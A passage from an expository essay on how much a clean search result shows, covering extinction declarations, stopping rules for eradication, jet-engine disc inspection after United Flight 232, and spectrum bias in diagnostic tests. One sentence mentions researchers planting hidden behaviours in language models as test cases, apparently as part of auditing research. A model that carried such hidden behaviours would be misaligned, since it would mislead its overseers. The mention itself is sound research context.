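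Even well-calibrated declarations will include mistakes. IUCN's October 2025 update moved six species to Extinct. If each independently had a 95% probability of being extinct, there would be a 26% chance that at least one was still alive. The real probabilities may well be higher than 95%, but a Red List with hundreds of extinct species would need a much stricter standard to be free of errors.

### When to stop searching

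People who keep finding nothing have to decide when to stop searching. *Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) treats this as an economic problem for managers trying to eradicate an invasive plant. Stopping too early lets a surviving population spread and do damage, while continuing after the last plant has died wastes money. The paper looks for the number of clean surveys that minimises the expected total of the two costs.

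A simple version of the threshold follows from considering one more survey. Let P be the current probability that the plant is still there, s the survey's sensitivity, C the cost of the survey and D the damage if managers wrongly stop. If finding the plant allows them to prevent the damage, the survey saves P × s × D on average. It is worth doing only if this exceeds C, so managers should stop when

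P < C/(sD)

Each clean survey lowers P and so makes the next survey worth less. As long as s stays the same, managers therefore need to consider only the next survey when deciding whether to continue. If a survey costs $10,000, the damage would be $1 million and s is 0.5, the threshold is 2%. Starting from an even prior, managers reach it after six clean surveys. If the damage would be $10 million, the threshold is 0.2%, which takes only three more clean surveys to reach.

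Sakamoto, Kumagai and Goka (2017), in *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, used real costs from two sites in Tokyo. Monitoring cost 40,000 yen a month. At the Tokai site, they estimated that wrongly stopping would cost 59.8 times as much, or about 2.4 million yen. They also estimated that the probability that ants remained fell from 5% in month 33 of the programme to 1% in month 38, so each clean month reduced that probability by about 28%. With s = 0.28, the formula gives a threshold of 1/(0.28 × 59.8), or 6%. They calculated that the cheapest time to stop was month 33, when the probability reached 5%.

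Sakamoto and colleagues nevertheless recommended waiting for 1%. This raised the expected cost at Tokai by only 24%, from 534,000 to 662,000 yen, and they doubted that anyone could estimate the damage from an escape accurately. That estimate had little effect on the best stopping time at Tokai, which moved only from month 30 to month 35 when they varied the damage from 25 to 200 times the monthly cost of monitoring.

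The model used to calculate P can matter far more. Regan and colleagues applied their method to bitterweed, an invasive plant, and found that managers should declare it eradicated after three years of clean surveys. In *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, Rout and McCarthy (2008) analysed the same data with Solow's equation and got 11 years. Regan and colleagues' method requires estimates of how easily surveyors detect the plant and how long it persists, and Ramsey and colleagues criticise it for ignoring the uncertainty in those estimates. When the estimates are treated as exact, the probability that the plant survives falls by a roughly constant factor with each clean year. Solow's equation treats the sighting rate as unknown, and the probability falls more slowly, as it did for repeated software tests of uncertain sensitivity.

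The threshold rises as the survey's sensitivity falls. With the $10,000 survey and $1 million in damage, lowering the sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the threshold from 2% to 20%. At a sensitivity of 0.005, the survey is not worth its cost even if the plant is certainly there. Managers can therefore be right to stop searching for a plant that probably still exists, so their decision to stop is not evidence that it is gone.

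Declaring a species extinct is a separate decision with its own risks. Akçakaya, Keith and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring extinctions III*, describe the "Romeo error", in which people stop conserving a species they wrongly think is extinct and so may cause its extinction. Biologists also lose credibility when a supposedly extinct species reappears. Failing to declare an extinct species extinct wastes conservation money and makes extinction rates look too low.

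If the Romeo error causes a loss of L and wrongly listing an extinct species as alive causes a loss of W, declaring extinction has the lower expected loss when the probability of survival is below W/(W + L). This threshold is 5% if L is 19 times W, and 1% if L is 99 times W. Ramsey and colleagues point out that losses such as damage to biodiversity may be impossible to value in money, so many managers just choose 95% or 99% confidence. Choosing 95% still implies a ratio of 19 to 1, whether or not anyone has considered it. Labelling a species possibly extinct can reduce the loss from being wrong, if its habitat stays protected while people keep looking for it.

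## Crack inspection of jet-engine discs and what it leaves behind

Biologists cannot measure how often they would overlook a missing species, but engineers can crack pieces of metal on purpose and count how many of the cracks inspectors find. Inspectors who do well on these test pieces can still miss a large crack in a real engine.

On 19 July 1989, a titanium disc in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart. The aircraft crashed in Iowa and 112 people died. The disc had passed six inspections in 17 years of service, and a crack had been growing in it for nearly all that time.

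### The crack in the disc

*United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, traces the crack to a small defect in the wall of the disc's central hole, or bore. All six inspections used fluorescent penetrant, a liquid that seeps into any crack that reaches the surface. An inspector coats the cleaned part with the liquid, washes off the excess, applies a powder that draws the liquid back out of any cracks, and looks for glowing lines under an ultraviolet lamp.

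The last inspection took place 760 flights before the accident. Investigators concluded that the inspection process had discoloured part of the crack's surface, so the edge of the discoloured area marked the crack's size at the time. The crack was then 12.1 mm (0.476 inches) long. General Electric, which made the engine, calculated a length of 12.6 mm from the way cracks grow in this alloy. United's analysis gave a smaller crack, but the NTSB considered its assumptions unrealistic. Chemicals like those in the penetrant were still on the crack's surface, so the penetrant had got into the crack.

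The NTSB concluded that the crack was detectable and offered several explanations for why the inspector missed it. The disc hung from a cable that ran through the bore and hid part of the bore wall, so the inspector had to jerk the disc around to treat and examine that part. Powder falling from the cable could have covered the crack. Inspectors also often saw marks near the rim of these discs but hardly ever in the bore, so this inspector may have given the bore only a quick look.

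Flight Safety Foundation (1998) reports that penetrant inspection also missed a detectable crack in a fan hub that later broke on a Delta Air Lines aircraft. The human factors that the NTSB discusses in that case include a low expectation of finding a crack, which makes inspectors less vigilant. The prior and the sensitivity are separate numbers in Bayes' theorem, but if inspectors look less carefully for rare problems, a low prior also lowers the sensitivity.

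### Detection curves

In nondestructive inspection (NDI), inspectors find long cracks more easily than short ones, so engineers describe sensitivity with a curve instead of a single number. The probability of detection, POD(a), is the share of all cracks of size a that representative inspectors would find. AFGROW's *NDI Capability Evaluation for Cracks*, part of an online engineering handbook, notes that the chance of detection also depends on the inspector's ability and attitude, the working conditions, and the crack's location and orientation. The curve averages over all of these factors.

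To estimate the curve, inspectors examine specimens containing cracks of known sizes, without knowing where the cracks are. The analyst then assumes a shape for the curve, commonly

log[POD/(1 − POD)] = α + β log a

Each crack an inspector finds contributes a factor of POD(a) to the likelihood, and each missed crack contributes a factor of 1 − POD(a). A computer finds the α and β that maximise the product of these factors, much as it does for the frog surveys.

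Some instruments record signal strength. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* describes how analysts use these records to estimate the average signal for each crack size and the scatter around it. POD(a) is then the probability that the signal from a crack of size a exceeds the alarm threshold. Signal strengths carry more information than a list of finds and misses, so AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements* recommends at least 30 cracks for signal-strength data and at least 60 for find-or-miss data.

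Suppose inspectors have an even chance of finding a 1 mm crack, and the odds of detection rise ninefold each time the crack's length doubles.

| Crack length | Probability of detection | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 10% | 9 in 10 |
| 1 mm | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 2 mm | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 4 mm | 98.8% | 1 in 82 |
| 8 mm | 99.9% | 1 in 730 |

On this curve, inspectors would miss a 12 mm crack, about the size of the one on Flight 232, once in roughly 2,600 inspections. But such a figure depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. AFGROW advises putting most test cracks in the range where detection is between 10% and 90% likely, because very large cracks add little to the estimates of α and β. As a result, few test cracks are as large as the most dangerous cracks.

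If a cable hides the crack in 5% of real inspections, the true probability of detection levels off at 95% as crack size increases, and even a 12 mm crack is missed about once in 20 inspections. A trial on flat panels would not reveal this, because no cables block the view of the panels.

### Finding 29 cracks out of 29

Engineers often reduce the curve to one crack size, for which they can claim "90% detection with 95% confidence". NASA requires this standard for inspections of critical metal parts on crewed spacecraft. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) describes one accepted way to meet it, using at least 29 specimens with flaws of the same size. An inspector who finds all 29 flaws passes.

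If the inspector's true probability of finding such a flaw is 90%, the chance of finding all 29 is

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

A lower probability of detection means a lower chance of passing, so an inspector below 90% passes less than 5% of the time. With 28 flaws, an inspector at exactly 90% would have a 5.2% chance of passing, just over the limit.

As with the software tests Voas and colleagues proposed, the 95% is not the probability that an inspector who passes is good enough. If all sensitivities were equally likely before the test, the mean sensitivity after finding 29 cracks in 29 trials is 30/31, or about 97%.

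The test also fails many inspectors who meet the standard. An inspector who finds 95% of such flaws has a 23% chance of finding all 29, and one who finds 99% has a 75% chance. A test that allows one miss needs 46 flaws. AFGROW warns against counting two inspections of the same 29 cracks as 58 trials, because repeat inspections of a crack are not independent.

An inspector could find every flaw by calling every specimen flawed, as Koshti and colleagues point out, so the trial must include specimens without flaws. When inspectors record only finds and misses, AFGROW recommends at least twice as many uncracked sites as cracked ones.

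AFGROW calls the choice of 90% detection rather arbitrary. Nobody is really interested in a crack that inspectors miss one time in ten, but a higher standard would need many more specimens. By the rule of three, 99% detection would need about 300.

Inspectors also differ from one another. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) re-examines a 1973 study for the Space Shuttle, in which five to seven inspectors per method looked for 420 cracks. NASA used the results to set standard flaw sizes that 95% of inspectors were supposed to detect reliably. But the original analysts had too few cracks of any one size, so they pooled cracks of very different sizes. For one inspector, the pooled cracks ranged from 0.4 to 4.5 mm deep, and successes with deep cracks offset misses of shallow ones.

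Parker and colleagues reanalysed the data using the methods in the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), the standard guide to such trials. For X-ray inspection, the estimated crack depth that could be reliably detected rose from 70% to 83% of the metal's thickness. The figure for ordinary parts may be higher still, because the specimens had been chemically etched, which makes cracks easier to see.

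Parker and colleagues know of no failure in nearly 50 years that resulted from using the old sizes. This is limited evidence that the sizes are right, because designers assume that every part has a crack of the standard size in the worst possible place, and a part without such a crack will survive even if the standard size is wrong.

### The largest crack that can be missed

After a clean inspection, a part goes back into service with any cracks the inspector missed. Other things being equal, the largest of these will break the part first. The smallest crack an inspector can find is therefore a poor guide to safety. On the curve above, inspectors sometimes find a 0.5 mm crack but miss one in ten 2 mm cracks.

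General Electric calculated after the accident that a 2.5 mm crack at the front corner of the bore, where the stress is highest, would grow to failure in about 1,500 flights, and a 5 mm crack in about 650. If inspectors sometimes find 2.5 mm cracks but reliably find only those of 5 mm or more, a clean inspection supports about 650 more flights rather than 1,500.

The number of cracked discs that pass also depends on how common cracks are among the discs inspected. Suppose one disc in 10,000 has an 8 mm crack. On the curve above, about one disc in 7 million would have such a crack and pass. If a cable hides the crack in 5% of inspections, the figure rises to about one in 195,000, even though the cable hardly affects the detection rate for small cracks.

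### How a clean result enriches the hard types

Some flaws are also harder to find than others of the same size. The defect in the Flight 232 disc was a *hard-alpha inclusion*, a patch of brittle titanium that forms when molten metal absorbs too much nitrogen. Manufacturers look for such defects with ultrasound, which reflects strongly from cracks and empty spaces but only weakly from the gradual boundary between normal titanium and hard alpha.

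According to the NTSB, nearly all the hard-alpha inclusions that ultrasound had detected were next to fairly large voids. Inclusions without voids are harder to detect, so a clean ultrasonic inspection makes it more likely that any remaining inclusion has no void. This rise in the share of hard-to-detect types after a clean result is called *enrichment*.

Let wᵢ be the share of flaws that are of type i before the inspection, and sᵢ the inspection's sensitivity to that type. A flaw is of type i and escapes with probability wᵢ(1 − sᵢ). Dividing by the total for all types gives the new share:

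share of type i after a clean result = wᵢ(1 − sᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

Suppose 80% of flaws are easy to find and 20% are hard, and an inspection has a sensitivity of 0.95 for the easy flaws and 0.10 for the hard ones. Out of 1,000 flaws, it misses 40 of the 800 easy ones and 180 of the 200 hard ones. The inspection finds 78% of all the flaws, but hard ones make up 82% of the 220 that remain.

A second identical inspection misses 2 of the 40 easy flaws and 162 of the 180 hard ones. It finds only 56 of the 220, which lowers the average sensitivity from 78% on the first inspection to 25% on the second. Sensitivity falls because the first inspection already removed most of the flaws the method is good at finding. Hard flaws now make up 99% of those left, and each further inspection removes only about 10% of what remains.

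The total keeps falling, though slowly, because the inspection has some chance of finding a hard flaw. If that chance were zero, the hard flaws would be the undetectable share.

### Repeating a method or changing it

A less sensitive method can be more useful as a second inspection if it is better at finding the hard flaws. Suppose method B finds 30% of easy flaws and 60% of hard ones. Its average sensitivity is 36%, less than half that of method A, the inspection described above. The table starts from a 10% probability that a part has a flaw and assumes no false alarms.

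| Clean inspections | Share of flaws that escape | Hard flaws among these | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| A once | 22% | 82% | 2.4% |
| A twice | 16% | 99% | 1.8% |
| A six times | 11% | over 99.9% | 1.2% |
| A once, then B | 10% | 72% | 1.1% |

After one clean inspection with A, a clean inspection with B lowers the probability of a flaw slightly further than five more clean inspections with A would. Someone who assumed that A had its average 78% chance of detecting each flaw would expect six clean inspections with A to lower the probability to about one in 79,000, but it is actually about one in 86.

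This may be why six clean penetrant inspections gave so little protection on Flight 232. General Electric estimated that the crack was also long enough to detect at several of the earlier inspections. The NTSB acknowledges that the unusual metal around the crack's origin may have made it harder to find. That difficulty, or inspectors' expectation that they would find no cracks in the bore, could have affected several inspections in a row.

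Repeating a method can also repeat a mistake in reading its results. NTSB (2021) describes a hollow fan blade that broke on United Airlines Flight 1175. Thermal inspections in 2010 and 2015 had both produced a signal where the crack later caused the fracture. In 2015 the inspector marked the signal "paint", and the inspection ended in a clean result. The blade also passed a penetrant inspection that year, but penetrant can reveal only cracks that reach the outer surface, and this one had started on the wall of an internal cavity.

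Using several inspection methods does not help if the same flaw is hard for all of them to detect. Before the Flight 232 disc entered service, manufacturers inspected its metal twice with ultrasound, then with acid etching, then with penetrant. The flaw was an inclusion in the metal that probably had no large voids for ultrasound to detect. Etching shows only the surface, and General Electric etched the disc before final machining, when the inclusion may still have been below the surface. The penetrant inspection took place before the engine had run at full thrust, which started the fatigue crack. The NTSB concluded that etching the finished disc would have revealed the flaw.

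### Inspection intervals and crack growth

General Electric had calculated that a disc without defects would last at least 54,000 flights before a crack started. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divided this by three for safety and originally approved the disc for 18,000 flights. In effect, this assumed that the factory inspections caught every defect, a sensitivity of 1. The disc broke after 15,503 flights because a crack had started early at the inclusion.

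After the accident, the NTSB recommended that airlines maintain such parts on the principle of *damage tolerance*. Engineers assume that the part contains a flaw just too small for the inspection to detect, calculate how long the flaw would take to cause a failure, and schedule the next inspection before then. General Electric's discs came out of the fan section for inspection every 2,500 flights on average, but a crack at the front corner of the bore could grow from 2.5 mm to failure in 1,500 flights, too quickly for inspections at that interval to catch it reliably.

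Shorter intervals between inspections give inspectors more chances to find a growing crack, which is larger and usually easier to find each time. But more inspections will not find a crack in a place the method never reaches, just as more hydrophone passes will not find a dead beacon.

Ultrasonic inspection of these discs was weak at the rounded front corner of the bore. It cannot detect flaws close to where the beam enters the metal, and the corner's shape made it difficult to bring the probe close. Stress was also highest at the corner, and a smaller crack could cause a failure there than elsewhere. In June 1990 General Electric added an eddy-current inspection of the bore to its maintenance manual. This method induces electric currents in the metal and detects how a crack disturbs them. The NTSB expected it to find much smaller surface cracks at the corner than ultrasound could. General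 Electric also planned to replace each of the discs most at risk within 1,500 flights of a thorough ultrasonic inspection.

### Changes in finding and preventing hard alpha

Manufacturers have tried to make hard-alpha inclusions easier to detect. By 1990 General Electric was making discs from titanium bars 10 inches in diameter instead of 16. Ultrasound works better on thinner bars, and forging them may make an inclusion easier to detect by opening cracks around it. The company had also roughly halved the sensitivity of its ultrasonic equipment since 1971, but had added chart recorders, so inspectors no longer had to watch the signal continuously. The NTSB thought this made them more likely to notice a signal above the limit.

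SAE International's *Enhanced Ultrasonic Immersion Inspection for Titanium Alloy and other Metal Alloy Billets* (2024), a standard first issued in 1996, now sets out procedures for inspecting the bars. In *Ultrasonic Probability of Detecting Curves for Synthetic Hard Alpha Inclusions*, Thompson, Meeker and colleagues (2012) used a disc containing artificial hard alpha inclusions to measure sensitivity to the defect itself. They compared conventional ultrasound with a multizone method, which focuses separate beams at different depths.

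The FAA's *AC 33.70-3* (2023), guidance for engine makers, includes detection curves for penetrant and ultrasonic inspection. It also includes curves of how often hard-alpha inclusions exceed a given size, with separate curves for different combinations of bar and forging inspections. An engineer can therefore start from the inclusions likely to remain after those inspections instead of assuming the metal has none.

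The other approach is to prevent inclusions. From 1972 General Electric made these discs from titanium melted three times instead of twice, which gives hard alpha another chance to dissolve. In the example of easy and hard flaws, halving the number of hard flaws before a single inspection with method A would reduce escapes from 220 to 130. Repeating method A three more times instead would reduce them slightly less.

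Triple melting reduces the number of inclusions but does not eliminate them. In 1983 a compressor disc made from triple-melted titanium broke because of a hard-alpha inclusion that the factory inspections had missed. It broke after 256 flights, so even inspections every 500 flights would have come too late.

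## Diagnostic tests validated on the wrong patients

Engineers can choose the sizes of the cracks in an inspection trial. Doctors measuring the sensitivity of a diagnostic test, however, need people who certainly have the disease, and those with advanced disease are the easiest to recruit. The test may detect nearly all of them and still miss most people at an early stage. *Spectrum bias* is an error in measured sensitivity that arises when the cases studied are easier or harder to detect than those met in use.

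### The blood test for bowel cancer

In 1965 Phil Gold and Samuel Freedman of McGill University reported finding a substance in bowel tumours and fetal bowels, but not in healthy adult bowels. They named it carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA). Four years later Gold's group published a blood test for CEA that detected it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, a sensitivity of 97%. If that figure had applied to everyone with bowel cancer, and there had been no false alarms, a clean result would have lowered a 10% probability of cancer to 0.3%.

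But doctors already knew that these 36 patients had advanced cancer, as Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett point out in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*. Other hospitals soon got worse results. *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (LeBel, Deodhar and Brown, 1972) reports that the Cleveland Clinic detected 65% of bowel cancers when it first used the Montreal method unchanged, and 46 of 56, or 82%, after technical improvements.

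The improved test also produced more false positives. In Cleveland, 2 of 14 healthy people tested positive, as did 28 of 38 patients who had inflamed bowels but no sign of cancer. The second group is more relevant because doctors need a test to distinguish cancer from conditions like these. If the sensitivity is 82%, a negative result lowers a 10% prior probability of cancer to 2.3% using the specificity measured in healthy people, but only to 7.0% using that measured in patients with inflamed bowels.

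The severity of these patients' illness may also have mattered. Another group tested 41 patients with colitis, an inflammation of the bowel, and got one positive result, from a patient who turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues noticed that most of those patients were outpatients, whereas their own were extremely ill and needed surgery.

In *Carcinoembryonic Antigen in the Diagnosis and Management of Colorectal Carcinoma* (1974), Livingstone, Hampson, Gold and colleagues reported results by stage for 137 patients tested before surgery. In Dukes stage A, the tumour has not grown through the bowel wall, and in stage D, it has spread to distant organs.

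| Dukes stage | Patients who tested positive |
|---|---|
| A | 14% |
| B | 54% |
| C | 60% |
| D | 79% |
| All 137 patients | 65% |

The mix of stages cannot explain all of the drop from 97%. No mix of these four groups can average more than 79%, and a test with that sensitivity would detect at least 35 of 36 cancers only about once in 460 trials. Differences between laboratories and in the CEA level each counted as positive probably contributed. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* cites a series of 358 patients in which the test, with a fairly high cut-off, detected 4% of cancers at the earliest of four stages and 65% at the latest. LeBel and colleagues saw no link between CEA and stage in their patients, but sensitivity rises steeply with stage in both larger series.

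Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) used CEA as one of two examples in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They argued that unless a study includes a broad spectrum of patients both with and without the disease, a test can look better than it is, both at confirming the disease and at ruling it out. They distinguished this from a second problem, in which the people who interpret the test already know the diagnosis, or the people who make the diagnosis already know the test result.

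Doctors stopped using CEA to diagnose bowel cancer but kept using it to monitor patients already known to have the disease. Gold (1980) describes this monitoring as widespread.

### Measured sensitivity is an average

Suppose a disease has several types or stages, and a test has sensitivity sᵢ for type i. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of the cases in a validation study, the study will on average measure

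s = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ

For example, a test might detect 95% of advanced cases and 40% of early ones. Researchers validate it on patients of whom 90% have advanced disease, and get

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

Doctors then use it in a clinic where only 20% of the people with the disease have reached the advanced stage. Its sensitivity there is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.51

Suppose the test gives no false alarms. A doctor who relies on the published figure will think a clean result lowers a patient's chance of having the disease from 10% to 1.2%, but it actually lowers it to 5.2%. Of 1,000 people at the clinic, 100 have the disease, and the test misses 49 of them instead of the 10 or 11 the doctor expects.

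A larger validation study with the same mix of patients would not help, because it would only estimate the same 0.895 more precisely. People who plant faults in software or hidden behaviours in language models as test cases face the same difficulty, because they choose the mix themselves.

A test's detection rate can also depend on where the disease is, not just its stage. *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer* reports that when bowel cancer returns after surgery, CEA detects more than 70% of recurrences in the liver but only 15% of those confined to a single spot in the lung. A study with many liver recurrences would therefore overstate the chance of detecting such a lung recurrence.

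Specificity is a similar average over people who do not have the disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give a hypothetical example in which both averages change. A test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compares infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%. If the chance of infection before the test is 10%, a positive result raises it to 78% by the first set of figures and 50% by the second. The relative difference is much larger after a negative result, which lowers the chance to 0.3% by the first set and 3.3% by the second, about ten times as much.

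Usher-Smith and colleagues also explain why sensitivity often falls when a disease is less common. Many diagnoses depend on a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol per litre for diabetes. Measurement errors mostly misclassify people close to the cut-off. In a group with low glucose levels overall, few people have diabetes, and those who do tend to be just above the cut-off, where the test is most likely to miss them. A doctor who combines a low prior from general practice with a sensitivity from a hospital study will therefore tend to overestimate how strongly a clean result counts against disease.

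Spectrum bias misstates a test's sensitivity before anyone uses the test. Enrichment changes the mix of remaining cases after a clean result, as with the flaws in engine discs. A doctor who corrects for spectrum bias can therefore still overestimate the sensitivity of a second test of the same kind.

### The size of the effect across studies

Many validation studies recruit people with the disease separately from people without it. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to select people whose condition is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated how much difference this makes, using 218 evaluations of tests. They measured accuracy by the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds of a positive result in people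 with the disease divided by the odds in people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = [s/(1 − s)] × [t/(1 − t)]

Studies with a diseased group and a separate control group gave ratios 3.0 times as high as those from studies of the same test in a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 in ordinary patients, so its diagnostic odds ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. A study that tripled this ratio to 48 by inflating sensitivity and specificity equally would report 0.87 for each. A clean result would seem to lower a 10% prior probability of disease to 1.6%, when it actually lowers it to 2.7%. This error is smaller than the one in the example of early and advanced disease, but it reflects an average over many tests, and some will be much worse.

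A second set of 487 studies gives a less certain estimate because only five of them compared severe cases with healthy controls. Those five had diagnostic odds ratios 4.9 times as high as studies without this design, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 37. The overestimate was severe for a blood test for one class of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol dependence, so dividing a published odds ratio by three would not reliably correct it.

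The odds ratio can also hide errors that matter for clean results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that the ratio may hardly change when a bias has opposite effects on sensitivity and specificity. If a study reports a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, but the true values are 0.8 and 0.9, the ratio is 36 in both cases. A clean result would appear to lower the probability of disease from 10% to 1.4%, but would actually lower it to 2.4%.

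*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pools studies of a genetic test for tuberculosis of the spine. To check for spectrum bias, the researchers left out four studies that had recruited control patients whom nobody suspected of having the disease, and the overall results hardly changed. But the five remaining studies gave a sensitivity of 80%, with a confidence interval from 59% to 92%. A negative result would lower a 10% prior probability of disease to 4.4% if the sensitivity were 59% and to 0.9% if it were 92%, so the check could have missed a considerable bias.

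### COVID-19 antigen tests

Rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 detect proteins from the virus, usually in a nasal swab. To measure their sensitivity, researchers compare them with PCR, a laboratory method that copies the virus's genetic material in repeated cycles until there is enough to detect.

Dinnes, Sharma and Berhane (2022) reviewed these comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, in *Rapid, Point-of-Care Antigen Tests for Diagnosis of SARS-CoV-2 Infection*. Specificity was above 99% whether or not people had symptoms, but sensitivity was lower in people without symptoms. *Rapid antigen testing for COVID-19* quotes the review as finding that the tests detected, on average, 54.7% of infections in people without symptoms, and that one brand, BinaxNOW, detected 80.9% of infections in people with symptoms and 58.7% in people without. For someone with a 10% chance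 of infection before the test, a negative BinaxNOW result lowers that chance to 2.1% if they have symptoms and 4.4% if they don't.

People with symptoms are also more likely to be infected before they are tested. If someone with symptoms has a 50% chance of infection before the test, a clean result still leaves a 16% chance. The test's higher sensitivity in people with symptoms therefore does not mean that they can rely more on a clean result.

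The difference seems to come mainly from the amount of virus. Samples with more virus need fewer PCR cycles to test positive. *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests when used in mass testing* cites an earlier version of the Cochrane review, in which antigen tests detected 94.5% of infections that needed fewer than 25 cycles and 40.7% of those that needed more. If those rates applied to BinaxNOW, its results would imply that about 75% of infected people with symptoms had a high viral load, compared with about 33% of those without symptoms.

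Symptoms should make little difference to a test's sensitivity when people with and without them have similar amounts of virus. *High Sensitivity and NPV for BinaxNOW Rapid Antigen Test in Children* reports this pattern at a testing site for children while the Delta variant was common. Children with symptoms averaged 27 cycles and those without averaged 28.6, and BinaxNOW detected 92.3% and 92.6% of infections respectively. But both averages are above 25 cycles, where the earlier review would predict much lower sensitivities. A group defined as "more than 25 cycles" can contain mostly samples just above 25 or mostly samples with hardly any virus, and cycle counts from different laboratories may not be comparable.

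The definition of a case also affects the result, as it did for active and past lice infestations. PCR can detect traces of the virus weeks after an infection, when the person may no longer be contagious. If doctors want to know only who is contagious, some of the infections that antigen tests miss should not count as misses. The tests' sensitivity for contagious infections may therefore be higher than these figures, but researchers have no agreed reference standard for contagiousness.

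The 2025 update of the Cochrane review treats it as settled that the tests perform better in people with symptoms. It describes the earlier evidence on people without symptoms, and on different settings and reasons for testing, as unclear. The 2022 figures already suggest that sensitivity varies among people without symptoms, since it averaged only 49.6% in those with no known contact with an infected person.

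### Bias or real variation

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias", because a test's performance really varies between groups of patients. For example, one study they cite found that a positive exercise test for heart disease multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and by 3.8 in people with higher blood pressure. In the example of early and advanced disease, the sensitivity of 0.895 is correct for the patients in the validation study and becomes an error only when someone applies it to the clinic.

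The choice of term affects what people do about the problem. A test used on varied patients has no single true sensitivity, but people who think of the problem as bias may look for one to replace the wrong figure. If the problem is variation, researchers should report how sensitivity differs between patients, and readers should work out which figure applies to them.

"Bias" is still a fairer description than "natural variation" for a study that compares very ill patients with healthy volunteers, because it overstates the test's accuracy for practically everyone who might use it. Its sensitivity and specificity are correct for the people in it, but doctors don't need a test to tell those two groups apart, and Jaeschke and colleagues remark that almost any test can do so.

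### Recruiting consecutive patients

Researchers can avoid most of the problem by recruiting consecutive patients, meaning everyone who comes to a clinic with the complaint the test is for, before anyone knows who has the disease. The study then has roughly the same mix of cases as the clinic. It also needs many more people, because most will not have the disease. To get 100 cases, researchers have to recruit about 1,000 patients if 10% have the disease and 10,000 if 1% do.

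Validation studies also have to establish the true diagnosis of every patient, including those with a clean result. Jaeschke and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, that recruited patients with high, medium and low clinical suspicion of a clot. The reference standard was angiography, an X-ray of the lung's arteries that carries some risk. Doctors performed it on 92% of patients with more suspicious scans but only 69% of those with less suspicious ones. Of the 55 patients with a normal or nearly normal scan and a successful angiogram, 5 (9%) had a clot.

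The investigators followed the 150 patients with less suspicious scans who had no usable angiogram. None received treatment, and none developed a detectable clot within a year. Of these, 76 had normal or nearly normal scans, and including them lowers the share of such scans that missed a clot from 9% to 4% (5 in 131). In this study, leaving out unverified patients made a clean scan look less reassuring than it was. If some of those patients had had clots, leaving them out would have hidden missed cases and made the sensitivity look too high.

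Results from a study of consecutive patients in one clinic also apply only to clinics with similar patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing a test in one group of patients and evaluating it in another, with a wide range of disease in both.

### Subgroups and reweighting

If a study reports sensitivity separately for each type of case, readers can calculate the average for a different mix. They replace the study's shares wᵢ with the shares vᵢ among the cases where they will use the test:

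s in use = Σᵢ vᵢsᵢ

This is how 0.95 and 0.40 gave 0.51 for the clinic. With the stage results from Livingstone and colleagues, the test's sensitivity would fall from 65% in their own patients to 42% in a hypothetical group with 40% of its cancers in stage A, 30% in B, 20% in C and 10% in D.

Reweighting requires enough cases of every type. If a validation study includes 100 people with the disease but only 10 at an early stage, and the test detects 4 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for early-stage sensitivity runs from 12% to 74%. In the clinic where 80% of cases are early, a clean result could then lower a 10% prior probability of disease to anywhere from 2.4% to 7.3%, even if the sensitivity for advanced cases were known exactly.

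The new mix is difficult to measure because it includes cases the test misses. In the clinic with 20 advanced and 80 early cases, the test finds 19 advanced and 32 early ones. Estimating the mix from these detected cases would give 37% advanced instead of 20%, and a sensitivity of 0.60 instead of 0.51. Dividing each count by the test's sensitivity for that type corrects this, since 19/0.95 is 20 and 32/0.40 is 80. If the test finds no cases of some type, dividing does not help, because there may have been none or the test may have missed them all.

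Each subgroup's sensitivity must also be the same in both places. The CEA results by stage depended on the cut-off, and the antigen tests did much better in the children than cycle counts would have predicted. Narrower subgroups make the sensitivities more likely to carry over, but each contains fewer cases.

When nobody knows the mix of case types, the lowest subgroup sensitivity is still a minimum for the test's average sensitivity. If the test detects at least 40% of every type of case and gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers a 10% prior to 6.3% or less, whatever the mix. This limit does not cover a type of case that was missing from the validation study, because nobody has measured the test's sensitivity to it.

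## Weapons inspections in Iraq before 1991 and in 2002–2003

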